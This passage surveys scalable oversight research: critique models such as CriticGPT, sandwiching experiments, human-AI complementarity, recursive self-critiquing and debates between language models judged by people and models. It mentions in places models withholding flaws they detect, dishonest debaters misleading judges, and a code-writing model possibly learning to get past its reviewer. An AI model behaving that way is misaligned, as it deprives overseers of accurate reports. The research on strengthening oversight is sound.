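Splitting the work among separate calls to a model makes this harder, because each call receives only what the program passes to it. In the book project, the text of a new book could reach the final summary only through the lower-level summaries. The computation inside each call is still hidden, though, and a model may also add details it remembers from pretraining, as GPT-3's answers about NarrativeQA stories suggest. The restriction on what each call receives also caused the mistake about the marriage proposal. With the rest of the chapter as input, the model would have interpreted the request for a dance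 correctly, but a labeler would have had more to read to check the output.

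## Language models that help a person evaluate: critiques and sandwiching

In the book project, labelers had only the model's own shorter summaries to help them. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI built a language model that writes critiques, which are comments in ordinary language that point out flaws in an answer, such as an event missing from a summary. This model was closer to the helpers in Leike and colleagues' novelist example.

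In recursive reward modeling, the critic is agent A(1), and the ratings people give with its help would train A(2), the model that writes the answers. The scheme assumes that a critique is easier to judge than the answer itself. For example, a person who missed a date-handling bug in a program can usually confirm it once a critic points to the line.

### Critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, studied summaries that cover one aspect of a text. Labelers wrote more than 6,000 questions asking for such summaries, along with answers, about more than 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. In one story, the narrator admires a quiet king who does all the work himself, and finally thanks "king Steve. Minecraft Steve." An answer about the setting placed the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique was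 that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game.

The researchers trained a single model to imitate labelers on several tasks:

- answer the question
- predict, yes or no, whether an answer contains a flaw
- write a critique of an answer
- predict, yes or no, whether a critique is valid and helpful
- rewrite an answer, with or without a critique to work from

The researchers collected the training data in rounds. Labelers first wrote answers, and a model learned from these to write its own. Labelers then criticized and rewrote the model's answers, and once the model could write critiques, they judged those too. The same model wrote both the answers and the critiques, so the critic was never weaker than the writer.

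Saunders and colleagues gave labelers a summary of a longer passage and asked for every flaw they could find. Some labelers worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques from the model, sorted by its own prediction of how helpful each one was, and could adopt any of them. The assisted labelers found about 50 percent more flaws and took only slightly longer. On summaries written by the model, unaided labelers criticized 54 percent and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, while assisted labelers criticized 78 percent and gave an average rating of 4.9. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but labelers found more serious ones too.

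These numbers would also rise if labelers accepted bad critiques. The researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and record what the flaw was. Labelers found the planted flaw 27 percent of the time when working alone and 45 percent of the time with assistance. The people who had planted the flaws also checked the other critiques of their summaries. They considered 73 percent of the unaided labelers' critiques valid and 71 percent of the assisted labelers', so the help had not made labelers noticeably more gullible.

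The assisted labelers still missed more than half of the planted flaws, on a task that took a person around ten minutes at most. They came from the same group that had taught the model to write critiques, so the model may mostly have prompted them to be as careful as they already could be. Saunders and colleagues warned that gains on such an easy task might not carry over to harder ones.

#### Flaws that a model detects but does not describe

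The model could report a flaw in a summary by answering yes when asked whether the summary was flawed, or by describing what was wrong. Only the description is much use to a person who has to decide whether to believe the model. If a model's yes-or-no predictions are more accurate than its critiques, it has information about its mistakes that the evaluator never receives.

Saunders and colleagues measured this by having a model write two answers to the same question and choosing between them in two ways. In one, they kept the answer the model rated less likely to contain a flaw. In the other, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged how serious each criticism was, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious flaw. They then compared the quality of the answers each method kept, partly by how often the chosen answer beat the first one the model wrote. A perfect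 chooser scores 75 percent on this measure, because the first answer is the better one half the time, and the comparison is then a tie, which counts as half a win.

On the summaries, the yes-or-no predictions led to better choices than the critiques, and the gap stayed about the same across five models of increasing capability. The same was true of a logic puzzle in which the model has to find values that satisfy a list of conditions. But on long addition and reading-comprehension questions, the critiques led to better choices. Part of the gap on the summaries may come from models learning to recognize the writing style of labelers whose answers tend to draw criticism, which would let them predict a flaw without detecting one.

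Larger models were better at criticizing their own answers, even though people found those answers harder to fault. This favors the approach, since the critic has to keep up as the model writing the answers gets stronger. But a critic that improves without narrowing the gap between the flaws it detects and those it reports still leaves some flaws unreported. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that their method doesn't deal with problems a model cannot put into words, and suspected that the gap would be harder to close on realistic tasks.

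Saunders and colleagues did not complete the level either, because they did not use the labelers' improved ratings to train the model that wrote the summaries. They proposed this as a next step, followed by a model that criticizes critiques.

### Finding bugs in code

Two years later, OpenAI researchers moved from summaries to computer programs. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family of models, on questions and answers from the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. Most of the answers consisted largely of Python code.

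One task was to write a function that opens files only from the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's answer checks whether the file's path starts with the folder's name. CriticGPT quoted this check and commented that a user could get around it by giving another folder a similar name. For example, a file in "/safedir_private" would pass.

#### Planting bugs on purpose

CriticGPT learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward model trained on human ratings of critiques. But raters struggle to say which of two critiques is better if they don't know what is wrong with the program. The researchers used a procedure they called tampering:

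1. A contractor edits a program written by ChatGPT to add a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code.
2. The contractor tests the bug on an existing critic, which should miss it in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor compares three model-written critiques with their own description. They rate each on whether it mentions the bug, whether it omits any serious problem, whether it includes invented or trivial ones, and how helpful it is overall. The reward model learns to predict this last rating.

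Raters agreed with each other more when they had a known bug to refer to. Critics trained only on unmodified programs did far worse with the same amount of computation.

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on planted bugs and on natural bugs that ChatGPT had introduced. The natural bugs were more realistic but easier to find, because the set included only bugs that a person had already caught. For comparison, contractors from the group that rates ChatGPT's answers also wrote critiques. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

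Raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80 percent of the time on planted bugs and 63 percent of the time on natural ones. CriticGPT also caught substantially more of the planted bugs, mainly because the contractors made fewer comments. Many contractors also didn't know the software libraries involved, and some of the bugs were hard to find. McAleese and colleagues thought some people could surely beat the models, but OpenAI's actual raters, whom the critic is supposed to help, did not.

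The researchers then ran CriticGPT on answers that a first contractor had rated flawless, most of which contained no code. Whenever it reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer and the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When second reviewers looked at supposedly flawless answers without critiques, they rated only 6 percent similarly low. CriticGPT had already picked out the suspicious answers in the first group, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much reading a critique improves a person's judgment.

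#### Flaws found and flaws invented

A critique with many comments is more likely to mention the real bug, and also more likely to include trivial complaints or bugs that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues could choose a point on this scale without retraining the model. Their search procedure makes the critic quote a piece of the program, comment on it, and repeat. Out of 28 candidate critiques, it selects the one with the highest value of

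reward model's score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4. With a length bonus of 0.1 per comment, the short critique has the higher total, 1.2 to 0.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the long one does, 1.9 to 1.6.

The researchers could not say which setting is best for training. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of human ratings at each setting, train a model on each set, and compare the programs those models write. That was too expensive, so they assumed that ratings from people who catch more bugs would produce a better model. They noted that this might be wrong because a critic can remove some human biases while adding others, and if the new ones are consistent, reinforcement learning may exploit them.

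The team also gave contractors CriticGPT's critiques to edit. Contractors often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. On natural bugs, the edited critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's and much more complete than those contractors wrote alone. They contained fewer invented and trivial problems than CriticGPT's, though more than the contractors' own. The contractors therefore mostly filtered CriticGPT's comments. This was useful because a false alarm can mislead a rater, but a bug that CriticGPT missed was likely to stay missed.

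The programs were short, and none spanned several files. McAleese and colleagues did not look at bugs spread over many lines. They called the method only the first step of recursive reward modeling, and did not know when a further step would be appropriate or whether critiques would work for it.

### Sandwiching

Both critique projects used planted flaws to test whether assistance helped people judge better. Researchers can plant flaws in a program or a summary, but they can't plant the flaws that a stronger model will make. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, proposed a more general test. No AI system was better than people at everything, but on many tasks a model might already be better than some people and worse than others. A researcher could therefore "sandwich" the model between the two groups. The less capable group would have to get the model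 to do the task well, and experts would check the result at the end.

For example, people who can't program would train a model to write code, or people who speak only English would train one to translate into French. They may train the model, split up the task, or have the model explain itself, but they may not ask an expert. Cotra's main example was medical advice. GPT-3 was trained on far more medical text than any doctor has read, including a lot of rumor and outdated research, and by default it continued a question about symptoms the way an internet user might. The challenge for people with no medical training is to get good advice out of it without consulting a doctor or a textbook.

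Researchers would then adjust the method and try again until the non-experts succeed. The aim is a method that works on the first attempt with no experts to check it, because eventually no expert will know more than the model. Sandwiching can't test a method in that situation, since it needs people who can tell whether the answers are right.

#### A first experiment with an unreliable assistant

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues carried out a simplified version at the AI company Anthropic. Participants could only chat with the model, not train it, and multiple-choice questions with known answers replaced the experts. The two tasks were MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level, and QuALITY, the reading test from the New York University debates. Participants had at most five minutes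 for each QuALITY question, although reading the story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes.

The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter language model trained from human feedback to be helpful in conversation. Nobody had trained it to deceive, but it was often wrong and could sound confident when it was. It had the full text of the story. Participants could ask it anything and restart the conversation whenever they liked.

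| Who answers | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, using the best-rated of 20 written lines of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about 10 points higher than the best result for the model alone. Participants learned to trust its facts and distrust its arithmetic. On the exam questions, some participants asked the model about each possible answer separately and restarted the conversation in between, so that an earlier mistake couldn't influence later answers. Cross-examination in OpenAI's physics debates had a similar purpose. For questions about the stories, participants asked the model for a quotation and looked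 it up in the text.

These figures come from only four people per task. Each group originally had a fifth member who scored far higher than the others without help, 84 percent on MMLU and 89 percent on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues excluded the fifth members because the design requires participants who need the model, but this made it harder to see cases where the model doesn't help. The researchers also told participants the correct answer after each question, whereas real overseers would have to work out for themselves whether their strategies were working.

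The model also made people more confident. On MMLU, average confidence rose from 54 to 80 percent while accuracy rose from 57 to 75 percent. When the combined vote of the four assisted participants reached the maximum confidence of 99 percent, it was correct 81 percent of the time on MMLU and 88 percent on QuALITY. Participants often could not check a plausible false claim about a subject they had never studied. Partly for this reason, Bowman and colleagues did not consider chatting with a model safe enough for important decisions.

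The experiment provided a baseline for debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling but didn't test them. It also showed that tasks suitable for sandwiching already existed.

#### When help makes people correct the AI less

Researchers call it complementarity when a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone, as they did in this experiment. Later evidence suggests that complementarity is hard to achieve reliably. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), describes the risk that a rater given a persuasive explanation with the answer will always defer to the AI, which would remove the reason for having a person there. In one experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters improved with practice until the assistance no longer helped them.

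In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on eight sets of safety-related tasks. People corrected the AI's errors less often with the kinds of assistance they tested, even when their overall accuracy rose.

Seeing an AI's answers can raise a person's accuracy while making them catch fewer of the AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI system is right on 80 of 100 cases. A person working alone gets 55 of those 80 right, plus 10 of the 20 that the AI gets wrong, for a total of 65. Once the person sees the AI's verdicts, they agree with 79 of the 80 correct ones but catch only 4 of the 20 mistakes, so their total rises to 83. This is an improvement for a person who needs answers, but a loss for an overseer, whose purpose is to catch the AI's mistakes, and the higher accuracy score would hide that loss.

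Shi and colleagues also tried combining human and AI judgments after the fact. On average, the combined judgments were little better than those of whichever did better alone. People and models made different mistakes, so there was plenty of room for improvement, but none of the methods tested achieved much of it.

### Critiques of critiques

Recursive reward modeling also depends on the next level working, where people use help to supervise the helper. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether judging gets easier at each level. They reasoned that if checking an answer is easier than producing one, the same should be true of a critique, since a person has to produce that too. A long proof may be hard to review directly, but a critique of it has already identified the steps that matter.

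The procedure starts with two people each answering a question and explaining their reasoning. A third person reads both answers, writes a critique and gives their own answer. At the second level, another person reads two such critiques along with the original answers and gives their own answer. Nobody has to take sides, and unlike a debate judge, a critic may reject both answers.

In the first experiment, people did all the work. The 32 participants were university graduates, and they worked with 64 questions from each of five exams from China, covering English, mathematics, Chinese, visual reasoning and civil service aptitude. A second-level judgment builds on the work of five people, so the extra effort might explain part of any improvement. To account for this, Wen and colleagues also took majority votes among answers and among first-level critiques, with about the same total effort.

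| Exam | Answering alone | Judging two answers | Judging two critiques | Vote among first-level critiques, similar effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Visual reasoning | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 77.1% |
| Civil service | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose with each level of critique, and confidence did too in most cases. Wen and colleagues took this as support for their hypothesis. But the second level had only a small advantage over the vote. Each question is worth about 1.6 points, so the largest gap, in mathematics, amounts to fewer than three questions, and there is no gap on the Chinese exam. A third level reached 67.2 percent in English and 93.8 percent in mathematics, about four and three points above the best vote. Levels of critique seem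 to help, but asking more people could have produced most of the same gain.

#### People judging an AI system's critiques of itself

In the second experiment, a language model wrote the answers, the critiques, and the critiques of critiques, and people judged the last item in the chain. The questions were too hard for most of the participants. The model was Alibaba's Qwen2.5, in versions with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters.

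| Exam and model | Model's own answers | Person alone | Person judging the model's answers | Person judging its critiques | Person judging its critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 46.1% | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 63.3% | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, smaller model | 52.3% | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
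| English, larger model | 65.6% | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People working alone did worse than the model, but people who read two of its answers did better than it in all four cases. Adding critiques raised their accuracy in three cases. Adding critiques of those critiques lowered it in every case except the English exam with the larger model. The experiment therefore supports one level of critique, supports a second more weakly, and gives little reason to expect a third or fourth to help.

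Wen and colleagues also left out questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, because they needed its answers to vary in order to compare the levels. This removed the questions on which the model was consistently mistaken, where a human overseer matters most. They trained nothing between levels, so the experiment can't show whether errors grow or shrink along a chain of trained helpers.

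When models did all the judging, extra levels mostly brought no improvement. The researchers traced part of the difference between models to weakness at a basic task, which was answering a hard question after seeing one correct and one incorrect answer. Google's Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, reached the correct answer 42 percent of the time, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did so 56 percent of the time. Both are small models from 2024 with no specific training in criticism, so stronger models may do better.

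Some researchers have since trained critics for this purpose. *Critique-RL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train one model to criticize the answers of a second, fixed model, so that the second can improve them. Because a model reads the criticism, the method shows whether criticism improves answers, but not whether it helps a person judge them.

### What AI developers do with critiques in practice

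Leike had joined OpenAI by August 2022, when the company published *Our approach to alignment research*, its plan for aligning AI systems, which he wrote with two others. They named recursive reward modeling, debate and iterated amplification as the techniques they wanted to use, and said that recursive reward modeling was their main direction. Their examples were the book summaries, the summary critic, and a model that browses the web and supplies quotations to help people check facts. They also warned that AI assistance could amplify even subtle biases or weaknesses in the assistant.

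Of the methods developers have described since then, the closest to the recursion takes people out of much of the judging. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a model to write and check mathematical proofs. A verifier looks for mistakes in a proof, and the proof writer's reward depends on the verdict. Critics tend to invent mistakes, as CriticGPT did, so DeepSeek added a "meta-verification" step that checks whether the problems the verifier reports are real. This critique of a critique is part of the training. As the writer produces proofs that are harder to check, the system uses more computation to check them, and the results become new training data for the verifier, with no human labels.

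Recursive reward modeling leaves the final judgment to a person. That judgment is less necessary in mathematics than in most subjects, because a proof is valid or invalid whatever the user prefers, while a novel or a policy has no such standard.

Two methods from 2026 keep people in the process but give them a different role. Both train generative reward models, which write out an evaluation before they give a verdict, and both use critiques that people have written as a standard for those evaluations. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a language model counts how many points in the reward model's critique match points in the human ones. Precision is the share of the reward model's points that match, and recall is the share of the human points that it covers. The score is

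2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If people made six points and the reward model makes four, three of which match theirs, then precision is 0.75, recall is 0.5 and the score is 0.6. A reward model can't get a high score by listing every possible complaint, because the extra points lower its precision.

Human critiques are expensive. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses a small number of them to train MetaCritic, a component that writes a checklist of points a good critique of a particular answer should make. MetaCritic can then grade critiques of answers for which people had recorded only a preference.

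In these methods people help the model, the reverse of the summary experiment. The methods may well produce better reward models than training on preferences alone. But if people can't see a flaw unaided, their critiques won't mention it, and a reward model that learns to match those critiques isn't rewarded for pointing it out. Recursive reward modeling was supposed to remove this limit.

OpenAI's code reviewer writes critiques for a person to read. AI systems now write more code than people can check thoroughly, so Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, present a model that reviews each change and reports possible bugs. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025), who had also worked on CriticGPT, reported that the model reviews every change that OpenAI's staff submit to the company's code, and that over 80 percent of the developers'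 reactions to its comments are positive. The reviewer does much better when it can see the whole code base instead of only the changed lines, whereas CriticGPT had worked on short, isolated programs.

The reviewer checks finished code, so it provides the first half of a level, in which a model helps a person find flaws. The second half would use the developers' assisted judgments as rewards to train the model that writes the code. The reviewer is also part of the Codex model that generates code. Saunders and colleagues used one model for both jobs to keep the critic as capable as the writer, but such a critic may also share the writer's blind spots. Trębacz warned that in daily use, developers may rely on the reviewer too much and the model that writes the code may learn to get past the checks.

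## Debates between language models without further training

In the critique experiments, one model pointed out flaws and a person decided whether to believe it. A debate adds a second model that has a reason to expose false criticisms. In 2023, debates between students helped judges at New York University, but when Michael and colleagues replaced the students with GPT-4, the debates no longer helped.

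A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found a clear benefit from model debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, and later studies borrowed much of their design. In these experiments, researchers don't train the debaters. They give an already trained model written instructions to argue for an answer, then measure how often a judge picks the correct one. The 2018 proposal concerns agents trained to win debates, so these experiments test the earlier question of whether a judge can learn anything from such debates.

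### The standard design

Khan and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, the reading test of the New York experiments. They kept only hard questions about science-fiction stories and reduced each one to two answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. A debate goes like this:

1. Two copies of the same model read the story, and the researchers assign each copy one of the answers.
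2. Both copies write an opening argument of about 100 words at the same time, so neither can react to the other yet.
3. In the second and third rounds, each copy sees the earlier arguments and writes another.
4. The judge, who has never seen the story, reads the whole exchange and picks an answer.

Before each argument, a debater can reason in a section hidden from its opponent and the judge. It can also quote the story. A program marks each quotation as verified if the exact words appear in the text and as unverified if they don't. The researchers instruct the judge to trust only verified quotations.

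One QuALITY question asks why a magazine writer tells a story about his vehicle. In a debate on it, Alice might defend the correct answer, that he wants to make a point about what affects the economy most, while Bob has to argue that he is complaining about repair bills. The transcript would open with their first arguments side by side. Alice would explain where the anecdote comes in the article and quote a line about the economy, and Bob would quote the writer grumbling about a mechanic. In the second round, Alice might quote the sentence after Bob's, where the writer returns to the economy, and Bob might object that her first quotation comes from a different part of the article. In the third round, they would answer each other's criticisms. The judge reads at most 900 words. The marks on quotations only confirm that the words are in the article, so a debater can still quote them out of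 context.

For comparison, Khan and colleagues also ran consultancies, with a model as the consultant. They gave the consultant 300 words per turn so that consultancies and debates had the same total length. Each question came up twice, once with the consultant defending the right answer and once with it defending the wrong one. A judge who always believed the consultant would therefore be right half the time.

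### Two models helped more than one

The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, and the judges were language models and 21 humans. The researchers chose the human judges from 30 recruits based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions, without considering whether those decisions were correct.

| Judge | Without the story or any help | With a consultant | With a debate | With the story |
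|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% |

The human figure in the last column comes from the original testing of QuALITY. Khan and colleagues expected careful readers to score higher on their selection of questions, so debate probably didn't bring people as close to the ceiling as the table suggests.

They also calculated how much of the gap between an uninformed and an informed judge each format closes:

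(accuracy with help − accuracy alone) / (accuracy with the story − accuracy alone)

For the model judge in the table, debate closes a little over 60 percent of the gap and consultancy closes about 13 percent. With a consultant, the model judge scored only four points above the 50 percent it would get by always trusting the consultant.

Human judges' mistakes help explain the difference. They chose the wrong answer in 22 percent of the consultancies and 12 percent of the debates. In 74 percent of the failed consultancies, the consultant was defending the wrong answer and the judge could not get the key evidence out of it. It quoted passages that seemed to support its case and left out the rest. When no contrary quotation appeared, the judge couldn't tell whether the consultant was withholding one or none existed. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote the missing passage.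 In 67 percent of the failed debates, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly, often missing a line that would have settled the question. Michael and colleagues had found much the same with student debaters.

Human judges were also better calibrated after debates. When Khan and colleagues kept only verdicts given with at least 75 percent confidence, 65 percent of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94 percent of them. Pooling several judges' verdicts and weighting them by confidence raised accuracy in debates from 88 percent to between 95 and 98 percent.

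In this study, people who could comment after each round were no more accurate than people who only read the finished transcript, and model judges did slightly worse when they could interact. This goes against an idea that had come up repeatedly since 2019. Irving had come to think that a judge needs to talk to the debaters, and Michael's judges could ask questions. Interaction may not have helped here because a well-chosen quotation can answer most reading questions without clarification. That would not be true of the physics puzzles where the earlier debaters and judges had misunderstood each other.

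### Choosing the most persuasive argument

Training would teach a debater whatever persuades the judge. Khan and colleagues imitated a little of this pressure without training, using best-of-N sampling. The debater writes, for example, 16 versions of its next argument. A second model, which, like the judge, hasn't seen the story, estimates how persuasive each version is, and only the highest-rated one enters the transcript. The second model isn't told which answer is correct, so this step selects only for persuasiveness.

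The researchers ran a tournament between 20 debaters, made from four language models with different amounts of this selection. They rated each one on the Elo scale used in chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the probability that the first one wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

so a debater who is 100 points ahead wins about 64 percent of the time. Each debater also got one rating for the debates in which it defended the truth and another for those in which it defended the wrong answer. The difference between the two measures how much easier it is to argue for the truth.

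Every model found it easier to defend the truth, and the advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. Judges were therefore more accurate when both debaters were more skilled. This fits the central assumption of the 2018 proposal, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. Khan and colleagues suspect that earlier training on human ratings had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers, so selection had more room to improve their arguments for wrong ones. In a debate, the honest side also gets better at answering its opponent.

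The ratings came from model judges and only partly predicted how accurately people judged the debates. People were less accurate when judging debates between weaker models, as expected. But they were about equally accurate with two debaters whose ratings were 139 points apart, so different things seem to persuade people and models. Picking one argument out of 16 also optimizes the arguments only mildly compared with thousands of rounds of training.

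### How much the quotations contribute

Khan and colleagues tested three versions of the debate with model judges, in which debaters could use only quotations, only arguments in their own words, or both. Judges were most accurate when they saw only quotations and least accurate when they saw only arguments. Adding arguments to the quotations gave the dishonest debater more ways to mislead. The researchers still used both in their main experiment because that format is more natural for people to read.

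Parrish and colleagues had seen the same thing with human writers in 2022, when well-chosen passages helped readers but persuasive paragraphs didn't. The digit game of 2018 had a similar safeguard, since neither debater could show the judge a false pixel. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without a way to verify quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different version of the story, and a judge who hasn't read the original could never find out. They expect useful debates to depend on checkable evidence, such as experimental data in physics or a simulator in mathematics.

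The exchange between the debaters seems to matter much less. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and weaker judges got worse as the debate went on. In a one-round debate, both debaters write their opening arguments at the same time, so the judge reads two independent statements for opposite answers and no rebuttal. Much of the gain from debate on this test may therefore come from reading arguments for both sides, and little of it from having an opponent who attacks the weakest point, which Irving and colleagues thought was essential.

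### Removing the hidden text

Hiding a story from the judge is an easy way to give the debaters an advantage, but the AI systems the proposals are meant for would also reason better than their supervisors. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind therefore tested debate on nine sets of questions. A judge could in principle answer the questions in six of these sets from its own knowledge and reasoning or from the picture supplied. They took 128 questions from each set and reduced each to two possible answers.

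| Type of task | What the judge doesn't see | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | An article that the debaters can quote | QuALITY stories, yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and very hard science questions for which only the debaters get an expert's explanation |
| Closed | Nothing | Exam questions, common misconceptions, logic puzzles, arithmetic word problems with solutions written as code, and the same science questions without the explanation |
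| Multimodal | Nothing | College-level questions with images |

The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were four models ranging from the much weaker Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5. Debate beat consultancy on every task, though Kenton and colleagues cautioned that consultancy is probably easy to beat. The harder comparison is with a judge that answers directly, without help from any other model.

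| Judge | Debate compared with answering directly, article hidden | Debate compared with answering directly, closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No reliable difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

Debate also made no reliable difference on the questions with images. When there was an article, every judge did best by reading it, and even a weak model did better that way than by judging a debate between two stronger models.

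Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges on the closed tasks, since Gemma 7B may be too weak to follow a debate and Gemini Pro 1.5 has no stronger model to learn from. Debate helped those two judges slightly or not at all. Three rounds were no better than one, and choosing the most persuasive of four arguments did not make judges more accurate. Judges who reasoned in writing before the verdict did no better and sometimes worse, possibly because they relied on their own weaker reasoning and ignored the debaters'. Judges were slightly more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but the effect was smaller than on QuALITY alone and unclear on the closed tasks.

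The researchers also read 24 debates that their strongest judge had decided wrongly. In 11 of the 12 about logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use it. Even if a lie is easy to refute, the refutation doesn't help unless the judge can recognize it. Of the 12 debates about common misconceptions, six involved an ambiguous question that the dishonest debater had interpreted in its favor, a trick that OpenAI's physics debaters had also used.

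A simpler explanation for the weak results may be that developers train and select models to answer questions directly, and judging a debate is further from what the models were trained to do. Kenton and colleagues suggested training models to judge debates. Khan and colleagues had already improved GPT-3.5 as a judge on QuALITY by training it on 569 examples from the New York debates.

### Letting a model choose its side

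Giving each debater a fixed answer makes the results easy to score, but the 2018 proposal let debaters choose. Kenton and colleagues partly restored that choice with open debate, in which one debater, the protagonist, defends the answer the model would give if asked directly, and its opponent must defend the other. They compared this with open consultancy, an idea from Fabien Roger, in which a single consultant defends the model's own answer. They selected existing debates in which the assigned answer happened to match the model's own, rather than running new ones.

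Open consultancy is closer to how people use AI systems. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge of a consultancy. Bowman's participants were also in this position when they questioned an unreliable assistant in the first sandwiching experiment.

The model chose the correct answer on 88 percent of the extractive questions, 84 percent of the closed ones and 71 percent of those with images. A judge who always agreed with it would score 84 percent on the closed tasks while catching none of its mistakes. Judges in open consultancies came close to always agreeing, and they were about equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong. In open debates, judges agreed with the protagonist somewhat less often than in consultancies when it was right, but rejected its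 answer much more often when it was wrong.

Neither open debate nor open consultancy is better on every measure. On the extractive tasks, judges were more accurate overall in open consultancies, because the consultant was usually right and the judges usually believed it. If the verdicts are used to train the model, however, approving its mistakes teaches it to repeat them, and open debate carries less of this risk. Kenton and colleagues left to future work a version in which both debaters choose their answers freely and may pick the same one, as Irving and colleagues had intended.

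A debater may also be less convincing when it has to argue against its own view. Khan and colleagues noticed that models defending a wrong answer often conceded, which is partly why they chose the most tempting wrong answers for their debates. In October 2025, María Victoria Carro and colleagues tested debates on subjective questions and reported that models argue more persuasively for positions they already believe. They also found that judges tended to favor the second speaker when the debaters took turns, though Kenton and colleagues had found no significant effect of turn order.

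Developers had trained all of these models to be honest, among other things, and that training may have put the dishonest side at a disadvantage. Both Kenton and colleagues and Khan and colleagues acknowledged this problem. A model that was willing and able to deceive might argue for a false answer more successfully than any debater in these experiments, which weakens the evidence that truth has a natural advantage in debate.

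### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges in the QuALITY experiments had no reason to favor either answer before the debate, but people already have beliefs about most real questions. In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues tested judges with mainstream and skeptical views on controversial claims, and found that debate helped them more than consultancy did. When models judged the same kind of debates, those instructed to take on a human persona did better than both people and models given no persona.

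Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger test without hiding a text from the judge. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, and people who believed such aircraft never existed were likely to choose the false statement. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn.

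Each participant first chose a statement, then read one debate or consultancy and chose again. The study divided its 507 participants among five conditions, including group discussions, and about half of those in each condition started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. The table shows the main results for people and for models with no assigned belief.

| Judge | Help | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant change |
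|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes, better |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes, better |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Debate | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | Debate | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% | Yes, worse |
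| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes, worse |

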